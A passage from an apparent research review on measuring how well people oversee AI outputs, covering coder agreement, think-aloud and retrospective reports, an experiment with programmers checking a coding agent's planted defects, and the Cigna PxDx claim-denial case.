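Any count of monitoring statements depends on coders agreeing about what qualifies. Raw agreement is a poor guide when such statements are rare. Suppose two coders read 100 statements and each marks ten as being about the reviewer's own understanding, but they agree on only five of those. They also agree on 85 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

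kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each marked ten of 100 statements at random would agree on 82% of them on average. These coders agreed on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The low score is fair, because each coder rejected half of the statements the other counted as monitoring.

Rollwagen and colleagues had four researchers independently code a sample of what the nurse schedulers said. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and required a score above 0.67. The first scores ranged from 0.436 to 0.62. After the team revised the codebook, the scores were no better, at 0.420 to 0.546. The researchers then coded material together, simplified the codebook and had at least two people code each remaining interview. Discussion helps a team settle on definitions, but the resulting agreement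 doesn't show that an outsider using the same codebook would make the same choices.

Walendy and colleagues also had trouble getting coders to agree. Their kappa rose only from 0.43 to 0.51 after they merged and clarified codes. Agreement was much higher, at 0.71 and 0.73, for two codes that recorded the direction in which someone was tracing a signal through the circuit, and they limited their main analysis to those. Benz and colleagues reached 0.80 when they coded which features of a diagram or experiment students mentioned. Coders seem to agree fairly well about what people are referring to, but less well about what they are thinking. Statements in which people monitor their own understanding are likely to be among the harder ones to code.

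Jacobs and colleagues report agreement of 0.70 for students' thoughts, gaze and actions combined. Agreement on the thoughts alone may have been lower, because it is easier to agree on whether a student opened a comment or changed the code than on what she meant by "okay".

Software has made transcription much cheaper. Jacobs and colleagues used an open speech-recognition model on their own computers, and Walendy and colleagues used Microsoft Office, but both teams corrected the results by hand. Technical terms caused the most common errors in the circuit study. In a study of monitoring, a missing "not" would be a more serious error, because it would change "I'm not sure" to "I'm sure".

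Both teams also did their own coding of the statements. Language models could label thousands of transcripts, and researchers could check those labels against human coders' labels. But where agreement between the human coders is only 0.5, their labels aren't a reliable standard. A model might apply its own rule consistently and still misread what people meant.

### When people go quiet

People often stop talking when a task becomes difficult, which is when their monitoring would be most interesting. In Walendy and colleagues' study, participants averaged 96 words a minute on ordinary circuits and talked just as fast when an ink blot hid one component. They averaged only 72 on a circuit in which one component looked like a familiar type but worked as another. That disguised component is the closest thing in the study to a plausible mistake by an AI. One participant explained that they didn't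 know what to say because they were confused.

In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, students said nothing about 43 of the 380 AI comments they read. A researcher can remind people to keep talking, but asking what they are thinking about or whether they are stuck would turn the session into an interview. It is safer to record how long each silence lasts and treat the silence as missing data.

A specific remark can therefore be strong evidence that someone has understood, but silence is weak evidence that they haven't. Eye-tracking is more informative when it shows that someone didn't look, so the two measures complement each other. If the doctor looks at the creatinine result and says it is abnormal, researchers know that she saw and understood it.

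Experts may be unable to report some of their judgements. Ericsson and Simon wrote in 1980 that thought processes tend to become automatic with repetition, leaving few intermediate steps to put into words. By 1998, they were arguing that experts had not automated their thinking, since experts voice plans, evaluations and reasons when they think aloud. Much of their evidence comes from tasks in which even experts have to search for an answer, such as choosing a chess move in an unfamiliar position. But a radiologist who recognises a bleed at a glance may say only "bleed", and the transcript wouldn't show whether she had checked her first impression or trusted it.

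## Asking overseers afterwards how they reached a decision

An overseer who goes quiet when a case gets difficult can still talk about it once she has finished. Psychologists call this a retrospective report, and it takes three main forms:

- In free recall, the researcher asks her to say everything she remembers thinking while she checked the case.
- In a structured interview, everyone answers the same questions, such as what they checked first and whether anything made them doubt the AI. The answers are easy to compare, but each question hints that its subject mattered.
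- In prompted recall, she watches a recording of her screen, sometimes with her own gaze drawn on it, and says what she was thinking at each point.

Asking overseers afterwards can't slow their review or change how they think during it, provided they don't know questions are coming. It also suits work that requires listening or talking to others. *Cued retrospective reporting*, for example, used prompted recall with trainee air traffic controllers.

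The drawback of asking afterwards is that people forget. According to Ericsson and Simon, people can lose what they were just thinking within seconds of turning to something else, and after a run of similar tasks they remember little about any one of them. A radiologist who is asked at the end of a shift about the ninth of 40 scans will probably describe how she usually reads a scan. Van Gog, Brand-Gruwel and colleagues (2008), in *Uncovering cognitive processes*, warn that people reporting afterwards often leave things out or make things up.

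### Plausible causes that had no effect

People may also never have known what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explaining their own behaviour often choose a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would, rather than consult any memory of how the behaviour came about.

In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

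In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

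When asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said these cues had probably affected their answers. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who reported an effect with the number each cue had probably influenced. For example, if 40 students learned a cue and 20% of them gave the target answer, compared with 10% of those who had not learned it, the cue influenced about four students. If eight said it had influenced them, the ratio would be 200%. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, so students' reports that a cue had influenced them were weak evidence that it had.

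People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. They rated the film no lower than students who watched in quiet did, but 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

People who had only read descriptions of such experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an onlooker's guess. This standard is hard for professionals to meet, because even an accurate report may only repeat what they were taught. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, to some extent, how much weight they gave to different pieces of information, but they might have been repeating rules from their training. A radiologist who says she approved a draft because the ventricles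 looked normal may be doing the same. One check is to ask her what weights she uses and what weights she thinks a typical colleague uses, then see whether the colleague's weights predict her decisions just as well as her own.

The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. A student whose mother used Tide may have been right that this mattered, even if the word pair mattered too. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. The researchers also looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect.

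### Reasons for choices people had not made

The stockings experiment can't show which shoppers were mistaken. As a group they favoured the right-hand pair, but some might have chosen that pair wherever it lay. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who gave reasons that could not be true.

In one study, an experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

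People noticed 46 of the 354 switches, or 13%, at the time. Including those they mentioned in interviews afterwards, they noticed at most 26%. Even people who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% at the time. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a switch, found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. Some explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those features could not have been the reason for the original choice. Others clearly described the face originally chosen. For example, someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman might say they had picked her because she smiled. People sometimes still remembered their real choice even when they failed to notice the switch.

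Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews afterwards ruled out politeness as an explanation, meaning that people noticed the switch but didn't want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. The effect is not limited to faces. With jams and teas, people noticed no more than a third of the switches, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* applied the method to investments and pensions.

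*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. Choice blindness applies less directly to professional review, because participants judged which face was more attractive, a question with no right answer, and nothing depended on their choice. A doctor who has spent ten minutes comparing a summary with a chart has more to remember and more reason to remember it.

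Still, auditors often create a similar situation. An auditor who asks a doctor, "You approved this summary. Why?" tells her what she decided and invites her to justify it. It is safer to ask what she decided and what she remembers about the case before showing her the record.

### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's results but argue that the experimenters asked for information people never had. A shopper who paid no attention to the position of the stockings has no memory of its effect. People also cannot remember why they behaved differently from another group, or how they would have behaved in different circumstances. If a question supplies enough background for a plausible answer, people may find it easier to construct one than to search their memory.

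Both sides discuss an experiment by Norman Maier, published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Everyone who had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, credited the useless hint instead.

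Ericsson and Simon note, as others seldom do, that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, while those who said it came in a single step did not. This fits their view that people can report the stages of thinking that held their attention, but not those that passed too quickly. Their view doesn't explain why people credited the useless hint, unless they were guessing to fill a gap in memory.

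The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know what they are attending to, their plans and the intermediate results they reach. On both views, a doctor's account of what she noticed in the chart deserves more trust than her account of why she approved the summary. But Ericsson and Simon concede that most of the experiments in the dispute did not measure what people attended to, so this reading of the experiments is partly speculative.

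Specific reports are also more convincing than general ones. Ericsson and Simon give the example of people who say they broke a problem into smaller goals. People could easily say this without remembering anything, but it would be harder for them to name goals that fit the problem and their other behaviour without remembering those goals. Similarly, "I checked the kidneys" is weaker evidence than "the creatinine was 190 on Tuesday". In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, the test manager whose gaze did not match their account had described a general habit, not a memory of particular passages.

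### Replaying the screen or the gaze

A recording can help people remember specific moments. van Gog, Paas and colleagues (2005), in *Uncovering the problem-solving process*, had 26 people look for faults in simulated electrical circuits. Each person thought aloud during some tasks, reported their thoughts from memory after others, and reported them after the rest with the help of a replay of their gaze, mouse movements and key presses.

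Thinking aloud and the replay both produced more statements than plain recall about what people had done and how they had approached the problem. Only thinking aloud produced more statements about the principles behind a step, while the replay alone produced more about people's own thinking, which matter most to a study of monitoring. *Uncovering video-based learning processes* (2026) compared the same three methods with 26 students watching educational videos and also found that gaze replays drew out the most information.

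Neither result shows that the extra statements were true. A doctor who sees in a replay that she looked at a blood test for two seconds may conclude that she must have noticed the result. She may not even recognize the gaze as her own. Foulsham and Kingstone (2013) asked people to tell their own gaze patterns from someone else's on the same picture, and people were right only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Replays also don't always reveal more than questioning alone. In interviews to test survey questions, they uncovered no more problems, and fewer kinds of problem.

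In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 21 programmers who each spent up to 20 minutes on a task with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. Within minutes of finishing, the programmers watched a screen recording of their session in short segments and labelled each one with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or verifying a suggestion. They could also write their own label or press "I don't know".

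The programmers applied 3,137 labels. Verifying suggestions took more time than any other activity, averaging 22.4% of a session. A log of when programmers accept suggestions would miss some of this work, because they often accept code first and check it later. They labelled 61 segments as deferring thought in this way. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted while deferring thought, compared with 18% of those they had already verified.

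That difference suggests that the labels were at least partly accurate. However, the programmers already knew how the session had turned out, so someone who remembered having to fix a suggestion might have been more inclined to say they had put off checking it.

The label "deferring thought" meant accepting a suggestion with a plan to check it later, but no label covered accepting one unchecked with no plan to check it. Participants could have written a custom label for this, but they wrote only three custom labels in total. The study therefore can't show how often people approved code they never meant to check.

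Programmers pressed "I don't know" 353 times, and 244 of these presses came from two people whose recordings were unclear. These two may have needed a clear picture to recognize the moment they were labeling. But programmers may have been working out some of their labels from the video instead of remembering what they had been thinking, which would also be harder with an unclear recording.

### Having to produce an explanation

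None of these methods shows whether an overseer understood what she remembers looking at. Asking how well she understood it is unlikely to help much, because people tend to overrate how well they understand how things work. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their study, people rated their understanding of devices such as sewing machines, then rated it lower after writing detailed explanations of how some of them worked.

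Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of how things work. Being tested therefore doesn't by itself make people more modest. A doctor may be a good judge of whether she knows how to use an AI tool but a poor judge of whether she knows how it reaches its conclusions. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) similarly distinguishes understanding something from having a sense of understanding it, and argues that scientists may suffer from the illusion too.

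Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people without technical training who were using explanations of an AI's individual predictions. The explanations showed how much each piece of information raised or lowered a prediction, and participants had to work out from them how the AI behaved overall. In a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined that understanding.

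A lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate, so someone also has to score the explanation. Suppose two reviewers both rate their understanding of an AI's output at 6 out of 7 and then explain it equally poorly. One lowers her rating to 3, while the other keeps hers at 6. Judging only by the change in ratings, the second reviewer would seem to have known her limits all along, when she still hasn't noticed how poorly she understands the output.

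Scoring a reviewer's explanation of a decision turns the report into a test of comprehension, but giving the explanation can also change what the reviewer understands. For example, a doctor who approved a summary that wrongly described a patient's kidneys as normal may first notice the abnormal blood test while explaining how the summary follows from the chart. Her explanation will then reflect a better understanding than she had when she approved the summary.

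This helps if the aim is to catch the error before it reaches the patient. To measure how well she understood the summary when she approved it, however, the questioner should first record her verdict and confidence, then have her explain from memory before she reopens the chart. Researchers can measure how much explaining changes people's understanding by having all reviewers look at each output twice, asking a random half to explain it before the second look, and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

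### Questions to ask after a review

For the kidney summary, the evidence supports giving different weight to the answers to different questions:

| Question | Answer that deserves weight | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What did you check, and what did it show? | A specific finding that matches the chart | She may have forgotten some of what she checked |
| Did anything make you unsure, and what did you do about it? | A particular moment that fits the recording | She may invent a doubt to seem careful |
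| How does the summary follow from the chart? | An explanation that a colleague marks as correct | She may be working it out for the first time |
| Why did you approve it? | A reason that depends on details of this case | She may be giving a plausible reason that played no part |
| Did the AI's confidence score influence you? | Neither yes nor no deserves much | She can't observe what she would have decided without it |

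Researchers can answer the last question better by showing the score to some reviewers and not others. Ratings of an explanation's usefulness deserve similar caution, because the intensive-care doctors' ratings were unrelated to how often they looked at the explanations.

The questioner should ask soon after the review, about one case at a time, and should ask what the doctor remembers before playing any recording. The questioner should wait until later to ask her to explain her decision, because explaining it may change her other answers. If she reports a blood test that her gaze record suggests she never looked at, the questioner should then ask how she knew the result.

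## Comparing the measures in one experiment on programmers and a coding agent

Most studies of response times, gaze or self-reports use only one or two of these measures, so it is hard to tell which would work best on the same cases. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues compared several in *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), the experiment on people overseeing a coding agent. They planted defects in the agent's code and examined how detection of these defects related to time, typing, gaze, bodily signals and self-ratings.

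### Lapses that people noticed only afterwards

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students and four working professionals. The interviewees said they checked less when they were rushed, when little depended on the result, or when the AI had kept getting things right.

They differed in whether they noticed themselves doing it. One knew and blamed a lack of discipline. Another said they might not realise it when they were busy. A third became more careful only after the AI cited an article that did not exist. These accounts depend on memory and leave out every lapse the person never discovered.

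The interviewees thought that short prompts and skimming might reveal poor understanding, but neither is a reliable sign of it. A short prompt can be efficient, and someone can exchange many messages with an agent while typing little more than "fix this".

### Six tasks with sound and faulty code

The experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35. Six called themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each used the agent to write six short functions, such as one that totals members' bills. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

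Participants did one task of each kind, saw their results and then did three more in the same order. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their work had to pass the automatic checks before they could hand it in, but they were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality.

Smart glasses recorded participants' gaze, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.

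### From checking the code to finding the defect

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty version also ignored refunds, so if a member paid $50 and got $50 back, it returned $50 instead of zero.

A participant could make a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code", but neither would necessarily expose the defect. Testing a cancelled charge takes more thought, because it concerns a real requirement, but the code handled cancellations correctly. The diagnostic check was to enter a charge and an equal refund. Reading the refund logic closely could also reveal the defect.

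Dissanayake and colleagues followed the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results through these stages:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What happened to those that went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Agent delivered a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the automatic checks alone |
| Participant did some extra checking | 65 | 23 had only generic checks |
| Checks were relevant to the requirements | 40 | 5 tested for a different problem |
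| Checks produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 participants did not see what it meant |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Participant fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, for a total of 28, or 39%. (The paper's text attributes both to reading and editing the code by hand, while a caption attributes one of them to a generic check.)

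Extra checking was so common that it was a poor guide to who succeeded. Judged by the number of test runs, most of the failed attempts would have looked diligent. In 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks, participants never produced evidence of the defect. In five others they had the evidence and misread it, much like the students in Manzey and colleagues' simulation who opened every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis.

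Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They did extra checking about equally often, in 92% and 91% of tasks, but recognised the defect in 54% of second-round tasks, up from 31%. This suggests they had become better at choosing or interpreting checks. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested this and found the defect.

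The stages depend on how the researchers interpreted prompts and test runs. A second rater agreed with the first on 75% of a sample, with a kappa of 0.63. Silent reading is also hard to classify, because someone who studied the refund logic and misjudged it might leave no trace of having studied it.

### Which measures tracked detection

On average, the measures compared as follows:

| Measure | Defect resolved | Defect unresolved |
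|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, second round (out of 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 0.622 | 0.425 |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Average size of eye jumps | 7.1 degrees | 8.4 degrees |
| Heart and breathing measures | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

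Confidence ratings were nearly useless for identifying unresolved tasks, since participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 on 34 of the 43. On silent-defect tasks, their average confidence was 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second, although they resolved almost twice the share of defects in the second.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They had 86 programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function's output breaks a stated rule. The programmers weren't simply guessing, since they approved 74% of the correct assertions and wrongly approved 51% of the incorrect ones. But their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both, so it didn't reflect how much worse they were at judging the incorrect ones. Poor explanations raised their average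 confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation.

Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. When participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer than usual (a correlation of 0.26) and run more tests of their own (0.16). People who gave higher ratings in general had not reliably done more checking than people who gave lower ones. Sixteen participants resolved one of their two silent defects but not the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved.

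The result doesn't show that an employer could use such ratings to predict which approvals are unsafe, because participants gave the ratings after they had found or missed the defect. A participant who has just found and fixed a defect has an obvious reason to believe that she checked thoroughly. A rating given before she found it might have been no higher than usual.

Of 21 keyboard and cursor measures, the share of time without typing most clearly distinguished resolved from unresolved defects. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not distinguish them. This is consistent with people pausing to read and think, so a program that treats an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could flag the most careful reviewers.

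Bodily signals were the least useful measures. The pulse sensor in the glasses was too noisy to use. The watch's heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish between correct, silently faulty and visibly failing code, or between resolved and unresolved defects. Physiological arousal mainly declined over the session, perhaps because people were settling in.

Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, also found that heart rate variability and skin conductance did not distinguish students programming with AI from the same students programming without it. Blink rate and a measure of brain activity did, but each in only one of the two tasks. Telling whether someone is using AI is presumably easier than telling whether they are overseeing it well.

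### How the gaze result reversed

Across all 71 tasks, participants made about 20 fewer fixations per minute when they resolved the defect than when they did not. But the 16 people who resolved only one of their two defects made 7.4 more fixations per minute on the task they resolved. Both differences were statistically significant.

An invented example with three programmers shows how this can happen. Each reviews two silently faulty functions:

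| Programmer | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | Resolved, 130 fixations per minute | Resolved, 130 |
| B | Resolved, 160 | Unresolved, 152 |
| C | Unresolved, 176 | Unresolved, 176 |

The average is (130 + 130 + 160) / 3 = 140 fixations per minute for the resolved functions and (152 + 176 + 176) / 3 = 168 for the unresolved ones. This difference comes from A and C, who differ both in how often they succeed and in how they usually look at a screen. B is the only reviewer who can be compared with herself, and she made eight more fixations per minute when she succeeded, although the pooled averages suggest that successful reviewers move their eyes less often.

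The real data had the same structure. The totals imply that six people resolved both of their silent defects and 14 resolved none. Those 20 people account for 39 of the 71 tasks, but their data can't show how a person's gaze changed between success and failure.

Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) give another example in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*. Faster people tend to be more accurate than slower people, but each person becomes less accurate when hurrying. A gaze alarm based on the pooled result would mislead B, because it would go off when she made the eye movements that accompanied her success.

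The within-person result is also uncertain. In a model that accounted for task duration, round and position in the session, a higher fixation rate multiplied the odds of success by an estimated 1.67, but the 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 3.22. The 16 people were also comparing two different functions, so differences between the functions may have affected both their gaze and their success.

### Time spent checking and time spent repairing

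Time on task was among the strongest signals, and it remained strong in the same model. It includes the time people spent repairing any defect they found, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that people who check for longer find more defects.

Suppose two participants each spend 5.8 minutes checking the billing function. One notices nothing and submits it. The other then notices the wrong total and spends another five minutes locating the mistake, getting the agent to correct it and testing the new version. Their total times are 5.8 and 10.8 minutes, the same as the averages in the study, even though both spent the same amount of time checking.

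The typing data don't rule this out. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 6.7 minutes without typing for resolved defects and 2.5 for unresolved ones, so most of the extra five minutes went by without typing, but repair involves much more than typing. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, recorded how 12 experienced developers spent their time on 17 debugging tasks, all of which began after somebody had noticed that something was wrong. On average, they spent 12% of it reproducing the problem, 57% working out what was happening, 13% making the fix and 18% testing it.

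Those developers worked on real software, some of it over a million lines long, so diagnosis probably took a smaller share of the time in a short function. But participants in the agent study could also have the agent write the correction, which would leave them even less to type.

Time-stamped records could separate checking from repair. For the billing task, researchers would need to know:

1. when a test first showed the wrong total, or the participant first read the faulty line
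2. when the participant first showed that they had recognised the defect, for example by mentioning refunds to the agent
3. when the code became correct
4. when the participant handed it in.

People spend most of the time up to the second point checking and most of the time after it on repair. *Debugging Behaviour of Embedded-Software Developers* (2017) had already used a similar division, counting the time before a developer's first edit to the right function as time spent locating the bug. Locating the bug took longer than fixing it in all but one case. But the first edit is a rough dividing line, because people notice a problem before they edit the code.

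Even with these records, comparing the successful participants' time to detection with the others' total time would be wrong. The first measure ends when a participant finds the defect, so quick finders would make checking look unnecessary. Medical researchers face a related problem, since patients have to survive long enough to receive a treatment, and counting that waiting time in the treatment's favour exaggerates its benefit. *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* (Weymann, Krebs and Regier, 2024) describes several remedies, two of which would suit the coding data.

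In a landmark analysis, researchers would pick a moment, such as four minutes in, and keep only the participants who were still working and had not yet found the defect. They could then test whether those who had paused more by then were more likely to find it later. This excludes everyone who finished early, and the result may depend on the moment chosen.

A time-dependent analysis uses more of the data. Each participant counts as "still looking" until they recognise the defect or hand in the code. Researchers can then estimate, for each minute, the chance that someone still looking will find the defect. If that chance stays well above zero after six or seven minutes, longer checking is probably worthwhile. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded prompts, edits and test runs in sequence, so they may already have most of the data for this.

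People who keep looking may do so because they already suspect something. An experiment that required a random half of participants to keep checking for at least eight minutes would be more convincing. Researchers could also ask everyone to report defects without repairing them, so that the recorded time would not include repairs.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) have already measured time without repair. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, they gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested single lines of code and occasionally planted a bad one, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. They timed how long each suggestion was on screen before the student did anything. Students who took longer on average accepted fewer planted suggestions, but the correlation with failure was only −0.26, which is borderline statistically significant for 55 people. How often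 students pressed Tab to accept suggestions correlated much more strongly with failure, at 0.73, partly because failing meant accepting a planted suggestion.

Khojah and colleagues also excluded repair from their measure, since they counted only the time reviewers spent looking at the code, and reviewers typed their comments on a second screen. But the researchers did not score whether reviewers found the faults.

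Longer checking probably helps somewhat, but the near-doubling of time in the agent study likely overstates the benefit. A manager who responded by setting a ten-minute minimum could see less improvement than expected.

### Vigilance after a visible failure

Overall, participants appeared no more likely to resolve silent defects after a visible failure, even though such a failure might remind people that the agent can be wrong. They resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is rough, because by the second round everyone had already encountered a visible failure in the first.

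Dissanayake and colleagues then divided the later tasks by what came between the visible failure and the silent defect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjusting for the difficulty of each task.

Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, and the group with a correct task in between had only six people. One success could plausibly restore people's trust. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of drivers using automation, offers a similar hypothesis, that monitoring rises at once after a failure and falls more slowly as the automation works again.

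The counts are also slightly inconsistent. An overall rate of 40% after a visible failure means 14 successes out of 35 defects, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

### Differences between tasks and moments within them

The overall detection rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose:

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average minutes |
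|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended several classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 | 10.1 |
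| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Participants caught the most defects in the billing task, where they also spent the least time. Average times per task would therefore be a misleading guide to where people checked well. Individual scores are also weak evidence of who is a good overseer, because each participant had only two silent defects to find, and one may have been much harder than the other.

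All the tasks were short functions with planted defects. One participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes. In real projects, people have more reason to check but also far more code to read, so they could be better or worse at detecting defects.

Averaging over a whole task may also have hidden any signal in the gaze and heart data. Ten seconds of doubt about refunds would hardly affect the average heart rate over eight minutes. Fixations per minute don't show whether someone looked at the line that handled refunds.

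Response times can reveal demands on attention that people don't report. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 students read code with and without an AI chatbot while a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds. They pressed a button each time they felt it, and slower presses indicate that the main task is taking up more attention. The students responded 11.2% more slowly with AI, even after the researchers excluded periods of typing, but rated their workload about the same. They were still 6.9% slower in the quiz that followed, when they could no longer use the AI.

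Readings taken every few seconds could show whether a reviewer's mental load rose just before she found a defect. They would not show whether she understood the code, and in White and colleagues' experiment the students' quiz scores were too close to the maximum to reveal any link between load and comprehension. Answering a buzzer every few seconds is also distracting, so the method suits a laboratory better than a working day.

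## Using these measures to judge overseers at work

Few workplaces track reviewers' eyes or record them thinking aloud, but most review software logs when people open and close a case. When someone disputes whether a reviewer checked a computer's decision, these logs may be the only record of what the reviewer did. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer.

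### The Cigna case

In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figure came from internal Cigna documents. The doctors used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which compares the treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they don't match, the system marks the claim for denial and a doctor signs it off. Former employees said doctors did this in batches without seeing patients' records, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

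Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. In a statement that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software and denied that it was AI or an algorithm. The company said PxDx covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, paid the vast majority of claims automatically and never stopped anyone getting treatment, because the review came after treatment. It did not mention the 1.2 seconds. The doctors who signed the denials had an overseer's job, whether or not PxDx counts as AI.

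Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. The court held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

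That ruling depended on who made the decision, so the court did not have to establish how long anyone took. Judges generally assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not confirm the 1.2 seconds. The court dismissed all the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the terms that entitled them to payment. It also found that three of the six patients had no standing to challenge PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that their claims had not gone through the system and they had no evidence to the contrary.

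The main factual questions in the lawsuit against Cigna are still open. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the patients asked to proceed on behalf of 3 million people.

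### What an average of 1.2 seconds can establish

Even without the timing, the number of denials shows how little time was available for each claim. According to the documents ProPublica saw, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she averaged at most 9.5 seconds per claim. She could have examined a few files properly, but not most of them. At 1.2 seconds each, all 121,000 would have taken about 40 hours.

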